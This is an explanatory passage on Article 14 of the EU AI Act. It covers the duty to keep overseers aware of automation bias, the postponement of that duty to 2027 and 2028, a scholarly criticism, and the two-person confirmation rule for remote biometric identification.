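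Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and can ignore or override that output. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

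Making people aware of automation bias is a modest aim, since Skitka's students still made many errors after she had explained it to them. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier objected in 2025 that the Act puts the duty mainly on suppliers, although much of the bias depends on where and how people use the system. Article 14 goes further for programs that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. It requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider this disproportionate.
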